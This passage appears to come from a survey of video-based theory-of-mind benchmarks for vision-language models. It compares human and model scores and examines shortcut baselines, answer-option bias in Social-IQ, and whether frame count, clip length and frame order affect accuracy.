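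The wrong options probably explain more. The wrong goals are alternatives to the true goal, so the general activity often rules them out. For example, someone who has spent several minutes gathering bundles of wheat is presumably there to collect wheat. The wrong beliefs and next actions all fit the true goal, so to choose among the beliefs, the viewer has to notice how far the work has progressed at that moment.

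We therefore can't conclude that goals are generally easier to read than beliefs. In MMToM-QA, people answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly but only 88.5% of the goal questions, and GPT-4V also did better on beliefs. Li and colleagues' explanation, that goals depend less on a particular moment, may still be partly right. Testing it would require wrong goal options that fit the preceding activity as closely as the wrong belief options fit the true goal.

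The narrators' timestamps are imprecise, and the last frames sometimes show the next action already beginning. People may have predicted next actions better than models simply because they noticed this more often. The human scores also come from only four colleagues of the researchers, who answered 225 questions between them.

### The judgement of viewers

For emotions, irony and concealed motives, test designers mostly rely on people to watch a scene and say what is going on in it. In the Social-IQ 2.0 example, no simulator or flowchart records that the father is only pretending to scold his sons. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, scores 65% on Social-IQ 2.0, where guessing would give 25%. But models can get more than half of the answers right from the wording alone, without the video.

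*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses short films of 10 to 20 minutes with human actors. Sixteen annotators watched whole films, and each wrote questions about the two or three kinds of mental state they specialised in. Other annotators then wrote the wrong options. This produced 2,335 questions on 168 films. One question is why a woman with long hair did not protect herself from a man, and the right answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him.

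Each question has four options and comes with two film clips. The longer clip begins at the start of the film and averages about six and a half minutes, while the shorter one lasts about 42 seconds and contains only the relevant scene. Three people who saw the longer clip averaged 86.3% on 100 questions. The best model, LLaVA-Video-72B from 2024, was given frames and a transcript and scored 66% with the longer clip and 67.7% with the shorter one.

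A single annotator wrote the answer key for each question, though others could flag a question as too subjective. The majority vote of the three human participants matched the key on 91 of the 100 questions. On the other nine, the participants may have got a difficult question wrong, their vote may have tied, or the annotator's reading may have been debatable. These nine questions make small differences between high-scoring models hard to interpret.

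*R3-VQA* (2025) describes a different way to collect human judgements. About 200 participants searched YouTube for short scenes and wrote questions designed to defeat Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The organisers kept a question only if the model got it wrong. In the example scene, a man holds out his hand, but the other person fails to notice, so he moves the hand to his own head to hide his embarrassment. A third person realises what he is doing and pats him on the shoulder.

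Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong collects difficult questions, but also faulty ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 questions have a wrong answer key, and that the model correctly answers 70% of the other 95. It will miss about 28 sound questions and probably all 5 faulty ones. Faulty questions then make up 15% of the questions kept, three times their original share. R3-VQA evidently encountered this problem. Of 667 questions that Gemini got wrong, only 316 passed a check in which two experts had to approve each one independently. Reasons for rejection included a second plausible answer and a need for background information that the clip did not provide.

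The experts then drew up chains of events and mental states for the 316 clips, which last 67 seconds on average. GPT-4o turned the links into another 4,840 questions with five options each, and the experts checked them. One question is how Sheldon's revelation affected Penny's emotions, and the right answer is that she was disappointed to learn what a ring was really worth. This approach produces more questions from each human judgement, but any mistake in a chain carries over to all the questions made from it. On R3-Bench, a 2026 test that shares the "Read the Room" theme, Qwen3.5-4B scored 71% on one set of questions and 33% on the set labelled hard.

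*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relies more on models and involves people only at the end. A model extracted events and the characters' mental states from short dramas and from film and television clips in Chinese and English. Other models wrote questions, and an automatic filter removed those that were too easy to answer from the text. Four students then spent about 150 hours checking the remaining 2,340 questions against the videos. They kept 1,922, covering 258 videos that last six minutes on average. All but 100 of these questions are multiple choice.

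Many of the questions concern what one character thinks another feels. In one video, a wife sees a forged medical report, and her husband realises that she wrongly believes he is infertile. At that point, the correct answer is that he thinks she feels wronged. Once he sees her discover the real report, the correct answer changes to disbelief and guilt.

The students rated how reasonable each proposed answer was. This is a weaker check than asking for their own answer first, because people easily accept a plausible explanation they would not have thought of themselves. The human baseline is better evidence that the answer key is right. Five graduate students answered 250 questions between them and agreed with the key 88.8% of the time. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's 2026 model, scored 63.6% from 64 frames per video and 68.2% with subtitles added. On questions about what one character thinks another feels,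 people scored 84.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 52.1% without subtitles.

Human judgement is a reasonable standard for fiction. A film character has no feelings beyond those the writer and actors convey, so a reading that most attentive viewers share is unlikely to be far off. But people in unscripted footage have feelings of their own and may hide them well, so viewers can agree with one another and still be wrong.

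### How the scores compare

The table below gives the highest score that each benchmark's designers reported for general-purpose models that received the video with its accompanying text, transcript or sound. These models had no extra training, special prompts or other added methods. EgoToM is an exception because its figures are approximate and its best results for beliefs and next actions come from models that read the human narration without watching the video. The GridToM row gives the share of stories for which people or models answered the first-order question correctly in both versions.

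| Test | Guessing | People | Best model | Model and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 50% | 93% | 47% | InstructBLIP, 2023 |
| MuMA-ToM | 33% | 94% | 56% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 |
| GridToM | 25% | 99.8% | 24% | Qwen2-VL-7B, 2024 |
| SocialReasonBench | 17% | 89% | 73% | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 |
| EgoToM, goals | 33% | 90% | Over 80% | Several, 2024 |
| EgoToM, beliefs | 25% | 70% | 50% | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 |
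| EgoToM, next actions | 25% | 77% | 50% | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 |
| MoMentS | 25% | 86% | 68% | LLaVA-Video-72B, 2024 |
| AffToM | 25% | 89% | 68% | GPT-5.5, 2026 |

The low scores at the top of the table come from old models, so they are weak evidence of how current ones perform. GPT-4 answered 62% of the MMToM-QA belief questions correctly from the text alone, while o1 later scored 95%. Doubao-1.5-pro, a 2025 model, answered every first-order GridToM question correctly from the text alone.

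AffToM is the best evidence that a gap between models and humans remained in 2026, because it compares a recent model with people who were not on the project's annotation team. But some of the 21-point gap may come from GPT-5.5 receiving 64 frames and subtitles instead of the full video with sound.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

All these tests present a situation and ask about it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them sensibly during an interaction. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always chooses rock, a player needs literal theory of mind to predict another rock and functional theory of mind to respond with paper.

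A person who answers a question correctly will probably also respond sensibly, because people usually reason in much the same way when they answer and when they act. Riemer and colleagues argue that language models lack this consistency, so success at one does not imply success at the other. In their experiments, many open models predicted their partners' actions well but adapted to them badly, even when the partners followed very simple strategies.

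A low score on questions may also underestimate what a model can do with the same information in another kind of task. Shi and colleagues report that language models are much better at producing a lie that suits a character's aims than at recognising that a character is lying.

Questions have some advantages over tests of action. When a model plays a game badly, the result does not show whether it misunderstood its partner, the rules or the pay-offs. A model can also play well without considering its partner. For example, a program that repeats any winning move and changes any losing one will soon settle on paper against an opponent who always plays rock. With questions, a researcher can change only what one character saw and check whether the answer changes as it should. This method revealed the opposite errors of GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Some applications also consist largely of answering questions,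 such as explaining a scene to a person who cannot see it.

A model asked what Mary believes can infer from the question that her belief matters. In a conversation or a shared task, nobody points this out, and a model that would answer correctly if asked may never consider what the other person believes. A company that wants to know whether its assistant will notice a user's mistaken belief has to observe how the assistant responds to such a user when nobody asks about the belief.

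## Answering the questions without watching the video

A model can score well on a video test without using the video, by relying on general knowledge or on patterns in the wording of the answer options. Researchers check for this by withholding part of the input and asking the model to answer.

An answer-only baseline is the accuracy of a model shown only the answer options. If it is near chance, that model can't find the right answer from the options alone. A text-only baseline is the accuracy of a model shown the question, the options and perhaps a transcript, but no images. If it is near chance without a transcript, the model can't find the answer from general knowledge of how people behave either. A transcript is evidence from the clip, so comparing a baseline that includes one with the model's accuracy on the full video shows how much the images add to the dialogue.

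A low baseline is good evidence that a test requires the video only if the model answered the questions. Li and colleagues told models to give their best guess even without enough information, and *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test based on first-person video, forbids them to answer that the question is impossible to determine. Without such instructions, refusals would lower the baseline and make the test seem to depend on the video more than it does. Training a model on a dataset's own options can also raise the baseline, because the model can learn regularities in them that it might not otherwise recognise.

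### The flaw in Social-IQ

Social-IQ, released in 2019, has 6,090 questions about 1,015 videos of people interacting. In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) trained T5-small, a small language model, on the answer options alone. The model scored each option and chose the highest. On videos it had not trained on, it picked the right option out of four every time. On Social-IQ 2.0, which has mostly new questions and answers, it scored 63.35%, compared with 25% for chance.

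An LSTM, an older and weaker type of network, scored only 34.84% on the original Social-IQ when given just the answer options. Anyone who had checked the dataset with an LSTM would have found a small problem and missed that the options alone are enough to answer the questions.

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues swapped answer options between questions and retested the trained model. In one of their example questions, a woman is upset when she receives her score. The right answer is that the score is lower than she expected, and a wrong one is that she is pretending in order to trick her opponent. In another, a blond man seems sad. The right answer is that another man doesn't want his children raised with religion, and a wrong one is that the two men don't get along. The table shows each swap applied to the question about the score. It includes only one wrong option for brevity, but the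 accuracies come from tests with three wrong options.

| Change | Option counted as right | Option counted as wrong | Social-IQ | Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Her score is lower than expected | She is pretending | 100% | 63.35% |
| Wrong option replaced by another question's wrong option | Her score is lower than expected | The men don't get along | 99.97% | 59.66% |
| Wrong option replaced by another question's right answer | Her score is lower than expected | The other man doesn't want a religious upbringing | 25.03% | 24.72% |
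| Right answer replaced by another question's wrong option | The men don't get along | She is pretending | 23.76% | 23.72% |
| Right answer replaced by another question's right answer | The other man doesn't want a religious upbringing | She is pretending | 100% | 62.36% |

In the last row, T5-small chose irrelevant answers, such as a remark about a religious upbringing to explain why a woman is upset about her score, as reliably as the real ones. Its accuracy fell to chance whenever all four options had originally been right answers, or all four had been wrong ones. It had therefore learned to recognise how people word a right answer, whatever the question. The swaps don't show which words or phrases it relied on.

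Adding the question and the video hardly changed the result. On Social-IQ 2.0, T5-small scored 64.63% when Guo and colleagues added the question to its training input, and 62.28% when they added both the question and the video. A reader who saw only the second score might take it as evidence of a moderate ability to understand social scenes. Chen and colleagues used Social-IQ 2.0 for their training experiment, so the same doubt applies to their result.

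### The repair and its limits

Guo and colleagues repaired the dataset by replacing every wrong option with the right answer to a question about another video. All four options had then been written as right answers, so style no longer distinguished the correct one. On version 2.0, the answer-only score fell from 63.35% to 28.07%. Guessing on the 943 test questions would usually score between 22% and 28%, so the options alone now gave little help in finding the right answer.

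But the repair introduced a new cue, because the wrong options could now be about unrelated topics. A question about a woman's score, for example, is easy to answer if the other options concern religion and a card trick. With a redesigned model that processed all its inputs as one sequence, Guo and colleagues still got 57.23% from the question and options alone. Much of that result may come from matching the topic of the answer to the topic of the question.

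Adding the video to the question and options raised the score to 68.93%, and adding the sound instead raised it to 74.13%. These gains might also come from topic matching, where the model picks the option that mentions the people or objects on screen. However, the model scored only 26.46% with the options and video but no question, which is evidence against this explanation.

Guo and colleagues' results on their two repaired versions of the original Social-IQ are harder to interpret. Adding the video raised T5-small's score from 62.43% to 72.69% when the wrong options came from other videos. It lowered the score from 62.47% to 56.61% when they came from other questions about the same video, which makes topic matching harder.

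Guo and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so some of these differences may be noise. They also used the test questions to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate scores slightly. When they gave the model the transcript, video and sound together on version 2.0, it scored only 37.72%, so the scores evidently depend a good deal on how well this small model processes its inputs.

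### How later tests guard against shortcuts

Li and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B to screen the questions for EgoToM before people checked them. They described the camera wearer to the models only as a person called C and asked, for example, what C most likely believes. This is close to an answer-only test, because the question contains nothing about the situation. They gave each model the options in three shuffled orders and removed the question if either model was right every time. A model guessing at random would be right all three times on one four-option question in 64.

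Screening questions from about 6,400 clips left 1,700 goal questions, 1,200 belief questions and 3,900 action questions. If each clip had supplied one question of each kind, the screening removed about four in five belief questions but only two in five action questions. Style may explain part of the difference. GPT-4-Turbo had written wrong actions with more adverbs than the right ones had, so Li and colleagues had it simplify them. They did not do this for the beliefs.

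As a side effect, this kind of screening removes questions whose most plausible answer is right and keeps those whose most plausible answer is wrong, so sensible expectations are less useful on the final test than in everyday life. It also puts GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B at a particular disadvantage, and Li and colleagues then tested both models on the remaining questions.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues addressed this problem while creating MoMentS. In a first pilot with 268 questions, small open models answered more than half correctly without any context, and the researchers' own rewrites of the wrong options had similar faults. For the main dataset, annotators wrote the wrong options on a platform with a built-in language model, at first GPT-4o-mini and later GPT-4o. The model answered each question six times from the text alone, with the options in a different order each time. If it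 was right at least five times, the platform flagged the options as biased. Random guessing would trigger the flag on about one in 200 questions.

The table shows how often four small models were right when they saw only the question and options:

| Model | Social-IQ 2.0 | MoMentS pilot | MoMentS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.5% | 60.6% | 36.1% |
| LongVA-7B-DPO | 53.4% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
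| LLaVA-Video-7B | 56.2% | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 51.4% | 55.4% | 36.3% |

The final scores are still 10 to 15 points above chance. None of these models had been trained on MoMentS, so the scores don't rule out patterns that models could learn through fine-tuning, as they did with Social-IQ.

Kong, Zu and colleagues (2025), in *SIV-Bench*, filtered their questions about social clips from TikTok and YouTube differently. They discarded every question that three commercial models all answered correctly, then made the answer options similar in length and style. They expected the filter to catch questions that models could answer without the video. It probably catches some, but it also removes questions that all three models answered correctly by using the video, and it keeps a question with an obvious giveaway if one of the three models gets it wrong.

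Researchers can also remove the options. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tried this on six general video tests. On EgoSchema, a test of long first-person videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with five options. When it had to write its own answers, one language model judge accepted 23% of them and another accepted 30%. But when another model matched the written answers to the original options, it matched 74% of them to the correct one, so many of the rejected answers were evidently close enough to identify the right option. Open questions avoid options whose wording gives away the answer, but their scores depend heavily on the judge.

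### How much the video adds

The next table compares scores with and without images. The second column matters because a transcript contains much more information about a scene than the question and options do.

| Test and model | Input without images | Score without images | Score with video added | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-IQ 2.0, LongVA | Question, options, transcript | 64.6% | 65.4% | 0.8 |
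| Social-IQ 2.0, Qwen2-VL | Question, options, transcript | 64.6% | 72.0% | 7.4 |
| MoMentS, LLaVA-Video-72B | Question, options, transcript | 62.1% | 67.7% | 5.6 |
| MoMentS, InternVL2.5-78B | Question, options, transcript | 52.2% | 61.5% | 9.3 |
| MoMentS, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Question, options, sound | 48.5% | 55.6% | 7.1 |
| NEST, Qwen3.5-27B | Question, options | 44.1% | 76.0% | 31.9 |
| NEST, GPT-5 mini | Question, options | 41.6% | 73.4% | 31.8 |
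| EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Question, options | 47.6% | 80.6% | 33.0 |

The Social-IQ 2.0 figures come from *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Thumu, Mathur and colleagues, 2026). The text-only score is for Qwen2-7B, the language model underlying both LongVA and Qwen2-VL. LongVA barely improved on that score. Given the video without the transcript, LongVA scored 53.0%, almost exactly what Villa-Cueva and colleagues measured for a closely related version that received only the question and options. The frames seem to have contributed almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher, with 79.2% without the transcript and 82.1% with it. Researchers would need its score on the question and options alone to know how much the frames contributed.

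On MoMentS, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 40.1% with only the question and options. Adding the transcript of the relevant scene raised its score to 45.6%, and adding the frames as well raised it to 52.0%. The final score is 27 points above chance, but the model achieved more than half of that margin with the question and options alone.

Video helped most on questions about visual cues. Averaged across models, adding it to the transcript raised scores by 7.9 points on questions that annotators had marked as depending on body language, 6.5 on those about faces or gaze, and 3.6 on those about speech. Models did not reliably do better with sound than with a transcript. Without images, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did slightly better with sound (48.5% against 45.8%), but VideoLLaMA2-7B did worse (34.2% against 38.4%). With images, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did about equally well with sound or a transcript. These models may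 not make much use of tone of voice, even when given the sound.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents NEST, a test that uses 12-second clips of young children and the people around them. The annotators worked without sound, so their questions concern what they could see. Removing the images lowers models' scores a lot, even when a transcript replaces them. In a separate comparison, models given transcribed speech instead of video scored 20 to 36 points lower, depending on the kind of question.

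NEST also shows that some kinds of question are easier to guess than others. Qwen3.5-27B gained about 36 points from the video both on questions about shared attention and on questions about what someone was doing at a given second. It gained only 16 points on questions about what caused a reaction, because it already answered 60.5% of them correctly without the video. A reader can guess a likely cause from the question's description of the reaction. This makes theory of mind harder to test, because the questions are often about why somebody did something. NEST's questions are mostly about visible behaviour, so its large gains show that recent models can use video, but are weaker evidence that they infer beliefs from it.

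The starting point matters when comparing such figures. Piercy and colleagues therefore subtract chance from both scores and work out what share of the remaining accuracy survives without the video:

share = (score without video − chance) ÷ (full score − chance)

For EgoSchema, this gives (47.6 − 20) ÷ (80.6 − 20), or about 45%. For Perception Test, another of the six, it gives 12%. The same calculation for LLaVA-Video-72B on MoMentS gives 87%, but there the model still had the dialogue when it answered without images.

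### When a high text-only score is a flaw

People also use what they know about others to narrow down the options. Most people who heard that a woman was upset about her score would guess that it was lower than she had hoped, and few would suspect a trick. In the Bayesian account of theory of mind, this knowledge determines how plausible a mental state is before the observer sees any evidence, and an observer who ignored it would reason worse. Of the models Guo and colleagues tried on this question, only a version of T5-small with extra training on social norms and moral stories got it right, which they credit to its common-sense knowledge.

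*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) defends models on similar grounds. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 language models only the answer options from three written tests of school and academic knowledge. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on school science. They then examined 180 pieces of reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking the messiest number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On the science test, the models' reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time when they chose the right option, and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one.

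Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues also show how to check a suspected cue by editing the options. In one question, the options for what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

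This is a better defence of the models than of video tests. Reconstructing a question from its options takes some skill, but it requires no information about the people in the clip. If researchers present a score as evidence that a model can read faces or track who saw what, they have to show that the score depends on the clip.

Stylistic cues in the answer options, as in Social-IQ, are a flaw in any test because they have no connection with anyone's mental state. They do the most harm when researchers train on the dataset. Ordinary social knowledge is a legitimate part of the answer if the test is meant to measure social reasoning in general, but a test of what models learn from watching should count only the improvement over the text-only score. Dialogue is real evidence about the characters, so a high score from a transcript can reflect good reasoning about minds, though it doesn't show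 that the model needed the pictures.

A high text-only score also does not show that a model would fail without the shortcut. For 483 of the 661 video questions in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), at least one of ten models answered correctly without the video, typically because the question pointed to a common object or action. On the other 178 questions, the models scored between 75% and 97% with the video. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports a similar result for SIQA, a written test of social common sense. Models could solve 52% of its questions from the options alone. With the full questions, accuracy was 87% on that group and 73% on the rest. Reporting separate scores for the questions that models cannot answer by shortcut is therefore more informative than discarding the whole test.

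Having people answer without the video too would be a simple way to tell social knowledge from giveaway wording. If they also got about half of the questions right, social knowledge would probably explain a model's 50%. If they did no better than chance while the model scored 60%, the model would probably be using a pattern in the wording that people don't notice.

Paired clips such as Films A and B offer another check. If both clips have the same question and options but different right answers, a model that doesn't see the clips has no basis for changing its answer between them, and the same answer can be right for only one clip.

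## Whether the length and order of the video matter

A question may require images without depending on how events unfold over time. For example, one good frame can show that a woman is crying at a kitchen table, but a viewer needs at least two moments and their order to tell whether she was already crying when her husband came in. A low text-only baseline does not distinguish these two questions, because a model without images would do badly on both. To show that a test measures reasoning over time, researchers need controls that keep the images but remove information about time.

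### Tests that take away time

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) defines two quantities for this purpose:

multi-frame gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy on a single frame

order gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy on the same frames shuffled

A third comparison, between short and long clips, shows how much the earlier footage adds.

In Films A and B, which contain the same four shots in different orders, both gains should be large. A model that receives only the final frame has identical input for the two films, so it can't average more than 50% on the pair. Shuffling all the frames has the same effect. If the model scores 90% on the ordered films, each gain is at least 40 points. Most clips have no such counterpart, and the results can then have several causes:

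| Change to the input | Accuracy falls | Accuracy barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| One frame instead of many | The model used several moments, or the single frame missed the important one | One moment is enough, or the model makes little use of the others |
| Shuffled frames instead of ordered ones | The order helped, or the unfamiliar input confused the model | The question doesn't depend on order, or the model worked out the order from the pictures, or it ignores order |
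| A short clip instead of a long one | Earlier events helped | The last moments are enough, or the model can't use longer footage |

A model can often work out the order of shuffled frames from their content. If one frame shows a whole glass and another shows it in pieces, the whole glass came first. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) therefore treats the shuffling test as a measure of whether the presented order improves accuracy, not of temporal understanding in general.

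Some systems put a timestamp before each frame. If researchers shuffle the frames but leave the true times attached, the model can work out the original order from the timestamps, so *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* varies the timestamps separately from the frame order.

A single image may also contain many moments. In the animated-triangles task, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* presents each clip as a four-by-four grid of 16 frames in one image, because only one of the nine models accepted video. The grid keeps the order of events, so a good score would not show that one moment is enough to do the task.

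### Five seconds against thirty

EgoToM, the test based on wearable cameras, provides a clip-length comparison with people. For the subset of 225 questions, the four participants, who knew nothing about the project, saw either the last 5 or the last 30 seconds before the moment in question, at one and a half times normal speed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, give the scores:

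| Footage | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 seconds | 89% | 71% | 77% |
| Last 30 seconds | 88% | 72% | 78% |

The average barely rises, from 79.0% to 79.3%, possibly because the sample is small. If the questions were split evenly, there were about 75 of each kind, and chance alone could move a score on that many by about ten points. The comparison makes a very large benefit from the longer clip unlikely, but a benefit of four or five points could easily have gone undetected.

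Li and colleagues also found changes in both directions that the averages don't show. Participants got some questions right only with the longer clip, but on others they gave up a right answer they had chosen after the shorter one. The researchers suggest that the earlier footage distracted people from the final moment, which the belief and action questions are about.

Another explanation is that people can infer a lot from brief cues. For example, a hand moving towards a tool can reveal what someone is about to do. But the clips sometimes end just after the next action has begun, which would raise scores at both lengths and leave less room for the extra 25 seconds to improve them. This explanation is less convincing for beliefs than for next actions, because people still got more than a quarter of the belief questions wrong and so had plenty of room to improve.

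Even the thirty-second version left out at least 80% of the preceding footage, because every EgoToM question concerns a moment between two and a half and four and a half minutes into its source clip. In the lawn-mower question, for example, a participant may not have seen the wearer check the oil tank earlier. The result shows that thirty seconds of video is little better than five for these questions, but we can't tell from it whether the whole recording would help.

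People who watched five seconds of footage did much better than models that received frames from the whole preceding recording. Of the unmodified models that Liu and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on beliefs (46.7%) and GPT-4-Turbo on next actions (42%), but people scored 24 and 35 points higher. However, Gemini received 24 frames and GPT-4-Turbo 20. If these were spread evenly over at least two and a half minutes, they would be more than six seconds apart. Only the final frame would then fall within the last five seconds, so the models would have seen almost none of the movement.

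### Longer narration and longer video

Models on EgoToM gained more from longer written narration than from longer video. The comparison is uneven, because a longer narration has more lines while a longer video still yields the same number of frames. The source clips have 60 to 180 lines of narration per five minutes, so going from thirty seconds to three minutes increases the narration from roughly 6–18 lines to 36–108. For a model that receives eight frames, the same change widens the gap between frames from about 4 seconds to 26. Even with narration, accuracy on beliefs and next actions did not rise steadily beyond thirty seconds.

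Li and colleagues also suspect that models are weak at combining information across frames, because a version of VideoLLaMA2-7B that takes 16 frames did no better than the version that takes 8. The comparison covers only one small model from 2024, and 16 frames over three minutes are still 12 seconds apart. Weak integration could explain the result, but so could both versions missing the same brief events.

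The short films in MoMentS produce a similar pattern with more models. The short clips (about 42 seconds) and the long ones (about 388) end at the same moment. Villa-Cueva and colleagues gave six models the transcript alone, then the transcript with 64 frames:

| Model | Transcript, short clip | Transcript, long clip | With frames, short clip | With frames, long clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 45.6% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
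| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.4% | 46.0% | 51.8% | 46.6% |
| LongVA-7B | 41.5% | 41.0% | 44.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.4% | 41.3% | 44.3% | 38.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 62.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.2% | 53.3% | 61.5% | 61.1% |

Five of the six models did slightly better on the longer clip than on the short one when given only the transcript, but all six did worse on it when frames were added. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the earlier part of the film evidently contained some useful dialogue, and spreading the same 64 frames over the longer clip hurt the models more than that dialogue helped. The frames were about 0.7 seconds apart in the average short clip and 6 seconds apart in the average long one.

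Adding frames did not reliably fix this. On 1,500 of the questions with the long clip, going from 64 to 96 frames raised InternVL2.5-8B's score from 45.6% to 48.2% but lowered LongVA's from 45.5% to 42.6%. The effect of length also depended on which mental state the question was about. Short clips helped most with emotions and intentions, while scores on knowledge, desires and non-literal communication held up relatively well with long ones. This is plausible, since a face can show anger at once, but what someone knows may depend on a scene several minutes earlier. Nobody has measured how people do on the short clips, so MoMentS can't show whether the longer context helps human viewers.

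More recent models make better use of additional frames. On AffToM, Hu and colleagues tested models with 0 to 64 frames. All the models improved sharply between 0 and 8 frames. Larger models kept improving up to 64, while smaller ones levelled off after 16. Weak integration therefore depends partly on model size. The gain from 0 to 8 frames does not show whether a single frame would have helped as much as eight.

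### Single frames and shuffled frames

Few theory of mind studies test whether the order of the video matters. Li and colleagues included a last-frame-only condition and acknowledge that the last few frames are roughly enough for some questions, but they did not report a condition with shuffled frames. Villa-Cueva and colleagues reported neither condition for MoMentS, and the main results for AffToM and NEST include neither. Most of the evidence comes from general video tests.

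The largest collection is an audit of 115 of them by Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*. Earlier audits, going back at least to a 2022 paper by Buch and colleagues, mostly tried one kind of shortcut on one benchmark. Song and colleagues tried many on each, mainly with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-VL-8B:

- On 78 benchmarks, a single frame came within five points of the score on the full video in only 8 cases. Typically it added just 3.3 points to what a model could do from the text.
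- On 51 benchmarks, models that received 32 shuffled frames kept a median of 96% of their accuracy.
- On the same 51, models that received only a continuous tenth of the clip kept a median of 78%.

Most of these benchmarks therefore require a model to see several moments of a video, but don't require it to see them in order. Even on 6 of 15 benchmarks whose designers claim they test temporal reasoning, models kept more than 90% of their accuracy when the order was shuffled.

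As with text-only scores, these percentages include what a model would get by guessing. A model that scores 60% on a four-option test and keeps 78% of that score keeps only 62% of its margin above chance. With shuffled frames, it keeps 93% of that margin, so the effect of order remains small. The audit has no separate figure for theory of mind.

Smaller experiments mostly found similar results. In *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that shuffling also made little difference for commercial and open models of different sizes. *Video-HOCA* (2026), a test about physically impossible events, includes both controls for a large Qwen model. Showing the model only the middle frame lowered its scores on all the tasks that need reasoning,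 but shuffling 16 frames clearly lowered them on only one kind of question.

The closest of these experiments to theory of mind concerns emotions. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames of short emotional clips. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL's score went from 0.551 to 0.554, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and several others dropped only slightly. Specialised networks without a language model dropped sharply. Their drop may be partly due to having trained only on ordered frames, so it does not prove that recognising these emotions requires order. But the language models' stable scores do show that they gained almost nothing from the order of the frames. Such a model would not distinguish a clip in which relief turns into worry from one in which the reverse happens.

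Order has a larger effect when test designers choose questions that depend on it. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on brief events. Shuffling lowered the scores of three models by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points, leaving them with 71% to 87% of their original accuracy. On a subset of 300 questions, removing the frames that showed the decisive event lowered scores by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points. Shuffling did not lower scores on questions about whether an event occurred, but it did on questions that involved counting, describing or explaining events. Averaging over all question types can hide this difference.

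### Before and after someone finds out

False beliefs depend on when a person learns something, so a model has to track more than the order of visible events. Hu and colleagues wrote some AffToM questions in pairs about what one character thinks another feels, with one question about the time before an event and the other about the time after it, as in the story of the forged medical report.

Models did better on the "after" questions. When a model got only one of the two questions right, it was more often the second. Hu and colleagues also examined the written reasoning behind two Qwen models' wrong answers. On "before" questions, the most common mistake was to use information that the video revealed only later. The models apparently reasoned from everything in the video, not from what the character knew at the time.

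The "before" questions may also be harder because the characters still misunderstand one another at that point. Researchers could end the video just before the event, and a rise in accuracy would suggest that the later footage had been misleading the model. MoMentS avoids this problem by ending its clips at the moment the question is about, but this also makes the test easier in one respect, since the model never has to ignore later events.

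### What happened at a given second

NEST, the test of nonverbal interaction in early childhood published in November 2026, separates recognising a scene from following what happens in it. It has 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips. Huynh and colleagues report these scores for the public part of the test:

| Question | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main activity | 67.8% | 83.4% | 80.4% |
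| What someone is paying attention to | 88.7% | 91.7% | 84.0% |
| Whether attention is shared | 93.2% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| What someone does at a given time | 95.3% | 67.3% | 63.0% |
| What caused a reaction | 86.1% | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| What followed an action | 94.0% | 58.3% | 59.6% |

The models match or beat people at naming the activity, but fall about 30 points behind when asked what someone did at a particular second. Short actions are hardest, with typical accuracy across models of about 44% for actions lasting less than a second and 60% for those lasting at least five seconds. Huynh and colleagues suggest that short actions appear in fewer of the sampled frames. They may also be harder to recognise, since a quick glance is harder to notice than a child playing with blocks. Giving the same models more frames per second would help to separate these explanations.

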